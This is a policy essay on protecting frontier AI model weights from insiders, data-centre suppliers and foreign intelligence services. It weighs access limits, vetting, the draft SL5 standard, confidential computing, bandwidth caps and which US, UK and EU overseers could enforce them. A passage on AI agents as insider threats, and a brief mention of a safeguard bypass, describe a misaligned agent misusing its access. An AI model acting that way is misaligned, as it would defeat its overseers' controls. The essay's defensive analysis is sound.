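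On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to him, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

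The ruling makes this case weaker evidence of state-level theft than it seemed in January, though Gekker and colleagues still cite it as a theft for China's benefit. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is still worrying evidence about detection, because a more careful theft could probably go unnoticed for longer than the year this one did.

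### Twenty-two flags, two of them right

Even a very good screening test works badly when disloyal people are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are disloyal, and a screen that catches 90% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 1% of loyal ones. It will flag on average

(0.90 × 2) + (0.01 × 1,998) ≈ 1.8 + 20 ≈ 22 people,

of whom about two are disloyal. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, about 20 loyal people would lose their jobs, and there would still be a 19% chance that at least one disloyal person remained.

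Real screening tests are probably worse. In 2003 the US National Academies worked through a similar example for lie detectors, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also have flagged about 1,600 innocent people.

A second check helps a lot if it uses different information. Suppose an intelligence agency could check the 22 names against its own files with the same accuracy. It would flag, on average, about 1.6 of the disloyal people and 0.2 of the loyal ones, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags would be correct. This is a good argument for a central authority, but only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag people because they have family in China, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

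Now suppose the company skips the screen and cuts the number of people who can reach the weights from 2,000 to 50. If the two disloyal employees are no likelier than anyone else to be among the 50, the chance that at least one of them is there is

1 − (1,950 ÷ 2,000) × (1,949 ÷ 1,999) ≈ 5%.

That is lower than the 19% that remains with screening alone, and using both would reduce it to about 0.5%. If two people must approve every copy, a thief also needs an accomplice, and the chance that both disloyal employees are among the 50 is about 1 in 1,600.

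These figures overstate how well the limits work. A planted spy will try hard to get onto the list of 50, and a foreign service that knows who is on it will know whom to bribe. Loyal employees may also help a thief unknowingly, as Ding's colleague may have done if he thought that scanning a badge was just a favour. Still, the limits would have to perform many times worse than these figures suggest before the screen alone looked better.

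### Researchers, foreign colleagues and AI agents

A company can keep its access lists short only if its researchers can work without touching the weights, and many are used to broad access. They read each other's code, try out ideas on the latest model and talk freely about results. At the top security level, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would ban interactive coding on the systems that hold the weights, so staff would have to test and sign every program before running it there. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter the protected areas unescorted, and always in pairs. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among those thanked for contributing, though that doesn't commit either company to the draft.

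Thiergart and colleagues allow rougher experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, which should preserve some speed. They say their five tiers come as close to government clearances as private companies feasibly can, but leave open whether that is enough for SL5 without the government's help.

Clearances suit AI companies particularly badly because they normally require US citizenship. MacroPolo, a research group, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had done their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some will have become citizens since, but a company that gave only cleared staff access to its best models would exclude many of its strongest people from that work. Nuclear operators, by contrast, can admit foreign nationals after checking their identity and immigration status.

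Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests adapting the "technology control plans" that other companies use when foreign staff work near export-controlled technology. These plans set out what each person may see and how the company enforces those limits. Such a plan seems more practical than requiring clearances, and it limits the damage if the company misjudges someone.

Some insiders are now AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sketches a lab whose coding agents can reach some internal systems and whose model may gain wider access over time. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most US insider-threat rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover an agent with similar permissions. It recommends testing agents in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously and blocking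 harmful actions.

They also call the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable", which goes too far. A company can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access and record everything it does, which it could never do with an employee. But if the agent has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it, and the threat of prison won't deter any of them. Background checks are useless for agents, so almost all the protection has to come from limits and monitoring. A regulator could usefully require that an AI agent never be one of the two approvers for access to weights.

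### What an employer or a state may ask

US law restricts how far a company can vet its staff on its own. Most private employers can't use lie detectors. Employers generally can't favour citizens over refugees or permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export rules to justify unnecessary demands on non-citizens. A company also can't send its employees' fingerprints to the FBI without legal authority, which Congress has given to nuclear plants.

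The state also faces legal limits on vetting staff. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an engineer who had lost his career when the Pentagon withdrew his clearance based on statements from witnesses he could not question. The court held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such a procedure, and contractors' employees later gained a right to a hearing. In 2011 the court allowed NASA to run background checks on contract staff at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but the government was managing its own facility, and such checks would be harder to justify at an AI company's private office. Today the state could vet most AI staff only with their consent, which they can't give very freely if refusing means losing their jobs.

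Suspicion based on a person's origins or politics can be unjust and can also damage the country's security. Civil-liberties critics have a strong example in Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech. Officials withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties and kept him under restrictions for five years. He then left for China and led its missile programme.

Monitoring software that can detect an engineer copying weights may also detect one writing to a journalist or a safety regulator about the company's misconduct. A law could reduce this risk by protecting contact with the regulator, limiting the closest monitoring to the systems that hold weights, and letting employees appeal decisions to someone outside the company.

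### Access limits first, counterintelligence for planted spies

A regulator could do more than a central technical authority to reduce theft by most insiders. It can order every frontier company to keep access lists short, require two people to approve any copying, and make staff declare outside jobs. Its inspectors can test whether these controls work. Snowden and Ding both benefited from broad access and late detection, problems that could have been fixed without secret intelligence. A legal duty would also give companies a clearer right to run checks that employment law now discourages.

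A central authority is more useful against a spy whom a foreign service has planted or recruited with care. The FBI suspected the wrong man for years and identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for Moscow's file on him. No access rule or inspection would have produced that file. A central authority can also warn a company which of its teams a foreign service is trying to recruit.

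Such help is voluntary so far. The June memorandum listed staff vetting as a possible service for willing companies, and Mitch and colleagues likewise treat wider access to government vetting as a form of cooperation, outside their three compliance schemes. Congress has shown less interest and left staff vetting out of the guidance on model theft that it told the NSA to write.

If a government could choose only one overseer to reduce insider theft, the regulator would be the better choice up to SL3, where the insiders are mostly disgruntled, greedy or careless. At SL4 and SL5, a company would need both the limits the regulator sets and the central authority's intelligence.

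That intelligence is hard to use fairly. An agency may warn a company about an employee without being able to explain why, and the warning may be wrong. The company could move the employee to other work on full pay while it investigates, which is manageable when 50 people have access to the weights but much harder when 2,000 do.

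## Who would secure the data centres where models are trained

Even if an AI company lets only 50 employees access its weights, it still depends on people at other companies to keep them secure. Most frontier developers rent at least some of their computers, so the owner's technicians have physical access to the machines that hold the weights. Other companies design the chips, assemble the servers, and supply the power and network connections. A spy at one of these companies would not appear on the AI company's access list.

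### Six parties behind one model

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, depends on several companies. Nvidia designed the chips, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers built them into servers. The developer Crusoe put up the buildings, and Oracle installed the servers and rented them to OpenAI, which trains models on them. The site also needs electricity and external fibre-optic links.

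| Party | What a spy there could do | Main US overseer | What that overseer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build in a hidden weakness | Commerce Department, through export rules | Where the chips go |
| Server assembler | Add or swap a part | None for security in general | Suppliers to the government have extra duties |
| Data-centre or cloud owner | Touch the machines, control the software beneath the tenant's | FedRAMP, for cloud services that federal agencies use | Those services only |
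| Power supplier | Cut the power, measure how much the site uses | FERC and NERC, for the high-voltage grid | Reliability and cybersecurity of the grid |
| Network carrier | Copy or cut traffic | Federal Communications Commission | Little on security since it withdrew its 2025 ruling |
| AI company | Misuse a staff login | California's attorney general, and New York's from January 2027 | Whether the company follows its own plan |

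The strictest cybersecurity rules in the table apply to power suppliers, which could do little to steal a model, though an attack on the power supply could do great damage. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that destroying one specialised substation could take a data centre offline for months, and that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. Losing 0.1% of the data packets travelling between chips can also stall a training run. These attacks stop a model from running but do not give the attacker a copy. The main risk of theft on the power side is that fluctuations in electricity use can reveal clues about secrets such as encryption keys.

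Chip makers, server assemblers and landlords matter far more for theft, and none of them has a US regulator responsible for protecting model weights from spies. None of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied covers the security of AI chips or of data centres that train private companies' models. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, says that foreign adversaries find US data centres distinctively attractive because they hold concentrated sensitive data and advanced chips, and run on control systems that an attacker can manipulate. The steps it recommends for reducing the risk are voluntary for owners.

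### How far a developer's regulator can reach

A regulator with power only over AI developers would have no authority over most of the equipment at a site like Abilene, because the developer doesn't own it. It would also treat similar companies differently. Google designs its own AI chips and owns many of its data centres, so the regulator could inspect much of its supply chain. It could inspect less of Anthropic's, because Anthropic rents much of its computing from Google, Amazon and others.

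Supporters of a sector regulator can answer that the developer should be responsible for its suppliers. The regulator would forbid companies from training frontier models in any building that failed its security tests, and companies would write those tests into their leases. Landlords would probably agree because they want the business. Nvidia would have less reason to agree, since it has often had more orders than it could fill, although it would find a demand from every frontier developer at once harder to refuse.

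A legislature can also extend a regulator's authority beyond its sector by letting it oversee suppliers directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects companies that make safety equipment for nuclear plants. The European Union's financial supervisors have gained power over the technology companies that banks depend on most, and in November 2025 they listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses among them.

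A central authority would not be limited to one sector. CISA is already the lead agency for both information technology and communications, so it could quickly warn a carrier, a landlord and an AI company about the same attacker. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that SL5, unlike the levels below it, needs AI companies, cloud companies and the government to build a solution together. That is a good reason to have one body in touch with all of them. But the companies could still ignore its warnings, and a careless landlord could undo the precautions of an AI company renting its space.

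### What the SL5 draft needs before construction

Under the draft SL5 Standard, much of the work would fall to companies other than the AI developer. The draft is by Thiergart and colleagues, members of a non-profit task force that wants frontier companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. The first version, dated March 2026, deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare. It adds them to a NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

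The draft is meant to stop an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. It protects a company's most capable models, its research, and the data going into and out of them. It does not cover a public chatbot, because the protected network has no outside connections. The main intended user is a company whose AI does much of its research, and which therefore gains more from using its best model internally than from selling it. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a company could run models for users at all under SL5.

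The draft's ten families of controls cover the network, the building, the machines, the staff and the suppliers.

| Area | Main requirements | Who has to act | Latest good moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links between chips, approved code only | Chip designer | Before the design goes to the factory |
| Building | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling; radio shielding; filtered power; double-door entrances; alarms | Data-centre owner | Before construction |
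| Racks | Metal enclosures that block radio signals | Equipment supplier | Before the order |
| Network | Weights in a separate enclave inside one building, with a physical limit on outgoing data | AI company and data-centre owner | Before they settle the layout |
| Suppliers | Security terms that also bind subcontractors, tests for tampering | AI company | Before it signs contracts |
| Incoming data | Isolation until software or a person has screened it for hidden attacks | AI company | Now, because good detection still needs research |
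| Staff | Vetting and two-person rules | AI company | Before staff get access |

The measures in the first four rows are hard to add later. The shielded racks, for example, have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which means that only one ten-billionth of a signal's power may escape. Fitting them into a finished hall, around its cooling pipes and cables, would be expensive. Nobody can add a security feature to the silicon of a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to approach chip makers while a chip is still at the architecture stage.

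Timing is a reason not to wait for a regulator. A chip that goes into a data centre in 2029 may be in design in 2027, and Britain took more than a year to turn its telecoms law into detailed rules. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the task force is already building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies. The national sprint that Nevo proposes would put government money and expertise behind the same goal.

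Some of the draft's requirements may prove too expensive. Each enclave has to fit inside one building, and anything too large for its limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted drives. Companies that train one model across several sites normally exchange updates over fast networks throughout training. The draft raises the possibility of carrying updates between sites once a day, but says multi-site training might become infeasible.

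Much of the draft's physical security comes from documents that US intelligence agencies wrote for rooms where staff handle secrets. This supports the view that a central authority knows best how to build a secure data centre. The draft also lists things that only the government can supply, such as the NSA's highest grade of network encryption equipment. But it lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building, and lists as an open question whether that certification would mean much. The last two sections give good reason to doubt that it would. Certification would be more convincing if a regulator's inspector checked the building against an NSA specification.

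### Renting a computer without trusting its owner

*Confidential computing* is meant to protect an AI company's model from the owner of the data centre it rents. The weights arrive encrypted, and the hardware decrypts them only inside a protected area that the owner's software can't read. Before the AI company releases the key, the chip has to produce a signed proof of its identity and of the software it is running. If this worked perfectly, an administrator working for the owner could control every server and still be unable to copy the model.

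Nvidia has offered the feature on its AI chips since 2023, but existing products are not ready for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the ordinary processor next to the AI chip, and that commercial products do not claim to protect against physical attacks. A hostile computer might also combine several permitted operations in a way that leaks data. Researchers have proposed fixes, including chips that accept tasks only in an approved order, but it is unclear whether these will suit real training runs.

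The exclusion of physical attacks matters most here, because a landlord has physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory could defeat the protections on Intel and AMD processors and, through them, Nvidia's. Gekker and colleagues treat stronger hardware protection for weights as a research priority, partly for national-security sites where today's products are not good enough. For now, confidential computing helps against a hacker in the landlord's network or a nosy administrator, but it is weak protection against an intelligence service that has recruited a technician.

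A *hardware limit on outgoing data* is much simpler. A physical device enforces the traffic cap from the earlier examples, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it. The device is probably not hard to build, but the draft leaves companies to choose how many bits per second it lets through.

The number has to be very low for SL5, since the attackers can work for years. To make the theft of a one-terabyte model take three years, the limit would have to be

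8 trillion bits ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 85,000 bits per second.

At the earlier rate of 100 characters a second, that is enough for about 100 people to read the model's answers at once. This could be enough for a research team, especially if the enclave removed the model's long working notes before sending an answer, but not for a public service with millions of users. A thief who compressed the weights to half their size would also need only half the time to steal them.

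### An AI sector with a lead agency

ARI wants the president to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, a status that water, energy, banking and several other industries already have. The sector would include the companies that develop models, data centres, chip designers and factories, the platforms that deliver AI to customers, and power plants and cables built specifically for AI. That would put nearly everyone in the Abilene example under one lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that ARI wants that agency to be CISA.

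The lead agency could identify the most important companies and give them priority for help. It could have intelligence agencies assess the risks and share what they legally can. It could also bring companies and other agencies together to write security standards. AI companies would have to report serious incidents under a 2022 law, according to ARI.

As lead agency, CISA could not make data centres follow the standards. It is the lead agency for the nuclear sector, but the NRC inspects the plants and can close them. ARI seems to recognise this, because it separately asks Congress to have a CISA task force audit AI data centres' buildings, computer systems and staff security, and work with companies on "enforceable security standards". Those audits would do more to protect weights than the designation would.

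CISA has set out four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector: its assets should form a coherent group, their disruption should be debilitating, existing rules should leave a gap, and coordination should help. In 2024 the White House declined to add space systems, partly because they were already so much a part of other sectors. ARI argues that AI is different because nobody has comparable authority over its risks and because threats like weight theft have no parallel elsewhere. The point about authority is convincing, but cloud companies, carriers and power suppliers already belong to sectors with lead agencies, so an official who rejected space could reject AI on the same ground.

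Agencies would also fight over who leads. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy. The civil-liberties objections are stronger. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups have spent months pushing for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information on US citizens, and that lobbyists see the designation as a route to more funding and surveillance. Congress could address much of this concern by limiting the exchange to technical evidence of attacks, since protecting weights does not require keeping files on people who protest against data centres.

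### Britain and the EU begin with the building

Britain designated data centres as part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen months later, the UK government acknowledged in its own *Data centres* policy paper that they still had no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience. This is a discouraging precedent for relying on designation to secure American data centres.

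The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create the missing duties and give Ofcom the power to enforce them. Ofcom could inspect data centres much as it already inspects phone networks, order interim measures, and impose daily fines. The rules would cover any data centre whose computing equipment draws at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if only the owner uses the data centre.

Any site that trains a frontier model would exceed both thresholds. But a single rack of Nvidia's 2025 chips draws about 0.12 megawatts and has ample memory for a one-terabyte model, so a small site could hold a full copy of the weights and stay outside the law's scope. Megawatts are a poor measure of what a thief could take, though they are a sensible measure of how many people a power cut would affect. The Bill also exempts sites that the intelligence agencies run or that handle Secret and Top Secret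 data for the government, so moving weights into one would take them outside Ofcom's remit.

The duties fall on whoever provides the building, power, cooling and physical security. Ofcom could inspect the building's physical security but would have no obvious right to check whether a tenant requires two people to approve a copy of its weights. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), operators would have to send a first report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller one within 72, and then tell the customers it had probably harmed. An AI company renting space would therefore no longer depend on its lease to learn of spying on its landlord's network. The National Cyber Security Centre would also receive the reports, which removes one of the handovers that can fail when oversight is divided. Operators would have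 to report incidents that threaten security even if the service kept running, as it probably would during a theft.

The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The government introduced it in the House of Commons in 2025, and UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page lists a House of Lords version from June 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords planned to return to the Bill on 7 December. Even after it becomes law, data centres would have to wait for further regulations. Late amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, according to *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026). This could extend the law to server and equipment makers. A Lords committee still thinks the Bill is too weak and has called for wider rules and better-funded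 regulators, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

The European Union is further ahead in regulating companies that rent out data centres. Its NIS2 Directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024 (many were late), covers data centres, cloud companies, internet exchanges and energy suppliers. These operators must manage their security risks, including those from direct suppliers, and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The largest can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data-centre service, so an AI developer that builds its own may escape these rules. The AI Act and its Code of Practice partly fill that gap because they apply to the developer, but a different authority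 enforces them.

A government can also offer data centre owners incentives to improve security. Britain's voluntary Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, gives important sites faster access to the grid if they meet tests in areas such as the environment and local skills. Thiergart suggested a similar arrangement in 2025, in which companies that reach a high security level would get cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Grid connections are a serious bottleneck, so adding weight security to the Covenant's tests might persuade owners to protect weights sooner than a fine would.

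### When the data centre is abroad

A government's inspectors have no right to enter a building in another country without that country's consent, but the host can send its own. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore passed a law in October 2026 that will require licences for about two-thirds of its 70 data centres, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore. An American regulator might be happy to rely on Singapore's inspectors, but it would have less reason to rely on a host whose intelligence service might want the weights.

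Under the EU's law on banks' technology suppliers, supervisors may inspect a cloud company's premises outside the Union only if the company agrees and the host country's authority has been notified and does not object. Countries that resist foreign inspections sometimes give way under pressure. China kept American inspectors away from its accounting firms for years, but let them in during 2022 after Congress had threatened to remove the firms' clients from US stock exchanges.

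The United States has leverage over foreign AI data centres through its chips. Under a Commerce Department programme created in 2024, these data centres can apply to receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, they have to accept conditions that can include on-site reviews. The programme aims mainly to stop chips from being diverted, but the department could add conditions about model weights. Its leverage is greatest before delivery, because afterwards the host already has the chips and inspectors need the host's permission.

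Foreign sites can also face dangers that no inspection would remove. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to ARI. If a site has to move its work quickly, its staff may copy weights to places that nobody has checked.

The simplest rule avoids the need for foreign inspections by regulating the company at home. A government could forbid its developers to keep their most dangerous weights in any country that refuses to admit its inspectors, but let them run less capable models there. A sector regulator could enforce this through the developer's licence. An intelligence agency could advise on which hosts to trust, and would probably know things about them that inspectors could not learn from a visit.

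## Independence, secrecy and staying power

The NSA knows a lot about foreign intelligence services partly because it breaks into their computers. That work gives it interests that an AI company may not share, such as keeping a useful software flaw secret or getting early access to a powerful model. A sector regulator is vulnerable in other ways, because a rich industry can hire away its staff, wear down its leaders and lobby to shrink its budget. Protecting weights will take many years, so either kind of overseer would need to stay honest and competent for that long.

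### Flaws the NSA would rather keep

Suppose the NSA discovers a flaw in a network device that a Chinese ministry and an American AI company both use. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the AI company becomes safer, but the agency loses a way into the ministry. If it stays quiet, another country's spies may find the same flaw and use it to reach the company's weights.

The US government settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. The agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to respond. If they can't agree, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the NSA and the CIA as well as the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security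 departments. It considers how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how useful the flaw is for spying, and how likely others are to find it. The government normally informs the manufacturer within seven working days of a decision to disclose, and the board must reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

The NSA therefore doesn't decide alone. But the process may not cover flaws that the government obtained under a confidentiality agreement, and it doesn't cover badly configured systems, like the employee login that helped Hacktron get into OpenAI. Because the process is a presidential policy, a president can also change it without Congress's approval.

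Outsiders can't tell how often the board chooses to keep a flaw secret. The government has reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had kept secret after earlier reviews, but it did not publish how many others it was still withholding.

Keeping a flaw is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is

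1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 25%.

AI tools now find flaws much faster. If the yearly rate rose to a hypothetical 30%, the five-year chance would be 83%. Even a yearly review would then be too slow, and the board would have good reason to disclose many more flaws than before.

The conflict is even sharper in code-breaking, where an agency that sees a weakness first can warn the public or exploit it before anyone else knows. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant AI-assisted discovery about breaking encryption. It may also require security clearances for the people who do such work. According to two unnamed sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request.

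The NSA's record on this is mixed. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had designed. Researchers soon showed that its designer could have built in a back door, and NIST withdrew it in 2014 after documents leaked by Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so. But the NSA's public warning about encryption this December came sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

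### An overseer that wants to use the models

The NSA also wants frontier models for its own work. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying in August, "We want access to all the models." The agency was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

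The NSA has worked to keep its access to Mythos. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using the model although the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials were finalising a classified contract that would preserve this access but ban using the model on Americans' data. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency by June.

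As a keen customer, the NSA may hesitate to report that its supplier is insecure, especially if the remedy is to stop training the next model. But it also has a strong reason to prevent theft, because a foreign service with the same model could find the same weaknesses in American networks. Its interests therefore match the public's fairly well on keeping spies out, but less well on making a company slow down until it can keep them out.

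The NSA's copies may need guarding too. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the agency's director had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Defense One, 2026). Warner was relaying a conversation and gave no details of the test. Even so, his account is a good reason for the NSA to use models on the company's servers where it can, rather than hold another set of weights.

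The NSA's director is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive systems and also commands the military's Cyber Command, which attacks foreign networks. Before taking office, the current director, Joshua Rudd, promised to "maintain a strategic balance" between the roles in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). An AI company would find it hard to rely on this promise because it can't see how the director weighs one role against another. France avoids this problem by giving defense to a separate agency, ANSSI.

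### Reviews that nobody announces

In a 6 December report on the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models, VandeHei adds that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not name the models or explain why officials stopped them, but calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking".

The NSA's denial two days later is narrower than it looks. According to Lotz, the agency said its work with the companies lets them develop technology "at full speed with confidence". In the statement, it did not mention rejected models or deny that it had asked for a pause in code-breaking research. That pause is hard to reconcile with "full speed", since one of the sources in the Geo News story said it had delayed Anthropic by almost two months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the government's right to make such decisions. The agency may mean that it isn't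 slowing AI as a whole, which could well be true.

Secrecy has also spread to CAISI, which used to publish its test results. In June, after reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it continue publishing. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he praises the NSA's expertise but argues that open findings help other researchers.

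None of this shows whether the NSA checks how well companies guard their weights. If it does, and a company fails the check, the public wouldn't know, nor would the cloud companies, customers and investors who might press the company to fix its security.

### Nineteen days in June

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 how quickly the executive branch can act against an AI company. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a former White House official said this bypass could produce a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the bypass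 had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

Rozenshtein thinks the order most likely relied on export-control law, which lets the department impose a licence requirement through a private letter that takes effect at once. The law fits weights better than it fits a chatbot, because weights are a file that somebody could send abroad, whereas a chatbot's customers never receive the file. But letting a foreign employee in California see controlled technology also counts as an export, so a control on weights could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models they were supposed to make safer.

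The order also did little to prevent theft, since the weights stayed on the same servers. The department lifted it on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. A regulator might impose similar duties, but Anthropic and the department negotiated these terms in private, so other companies can't tell what the government expects of them.

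In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as de facto licensing. The administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for permission to release the model widely. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its best products are unlikely to treat such requests as optional.

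Conner's think tank leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but worries about favouritism, because a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

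"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of these releases, but the publicly known conditions mostly concern misuse, and none sets a standard for guarding weights. The government now has something close to a regulator's most severe sanction, but it lacks the inspections it would need to know when to use that sanction against a careless company.

### A small, rich industry and its regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the companies it oversees. AI companies could capture their regulator without bribing anyone. The regulator would need the companies' engineers to explain the systems, its staff might hope to work for the companies, and politicians would hear from the companies constantly.

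Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June shutdown was already a form of capture. Amazon's chief executive took the researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary, and the government acted within about a day, without any known independent check. Rasser concludes that a properly designed agency would carry "strictly less" risk of capture. This is too strong, because the shutdown episode lasted less than three weeks and an agency can favour an industry for decades. The case for written evidence and a fair procedure is much stronger.

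Aviation is a worrying precedent because the US has only one big maker of airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing's own employees do much of its safety checking, partly because it lacked the staff. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later criticised both Boeing and the FAA. But capture isn't always permanent. When a panel blew off another 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production.

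Losing staff could do as much damage as favouring the industry. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and AI companies can easily offer more. Suppose a regulator has 60 inspectors, replaces everyone who leaves, and needs two years to train a good inspector. If a fifth leave each year, about 38 will have at least two years' experience (60 × 0.8²), and if two-fifths leave, about 22 will. Inspectors who leave may also take detailed knowledge of one company's defences to a rival.

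Rasser's remedies include fixed and staggered terms for leaders, higher pay, a waiting period before officials can join the industry, several competing outside evaluators, and published findings. Rasser also wants Congress to fund the agency through appropriations instead of industry fees, which would make it less dependent on the companies but more exposed to budget cuts. A fixed levy might be safer, as long as the law set the amount and no company could reduce its bill by complaining about an inspector. The industry could easily afford it, since the $100 million a year that some policymakers propose for CAISI equals about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

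### Inspection files as a target

A regulator that collects every company's security plan creates a single place where thieves could steal them all. In January 2024 hackers got into CISA's online system where American chemical plants filed their security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any files.

In another case, hackers read the email of about 100 officials at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, for more than a year. The messages included sensitive information about banks' finances. After the regulator disclosed the breach in 2025, JPMorgan Chase and BNY restricted what they sent it electronically, according to Bloomberg. The breach therefore also reduced the regulator's access to information from banks.

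A central authority has the same problem, as the Shadow Brokers showed. Either kind of overseer could reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive files at the company. Inspectors would read them there and take away only their conclusions and a record proving which version they saw. This would be inconvenient, and a company might try to alter the files afterwards, but a thief would have to break into each company separately.

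### What two nuclear reorganisations achieved

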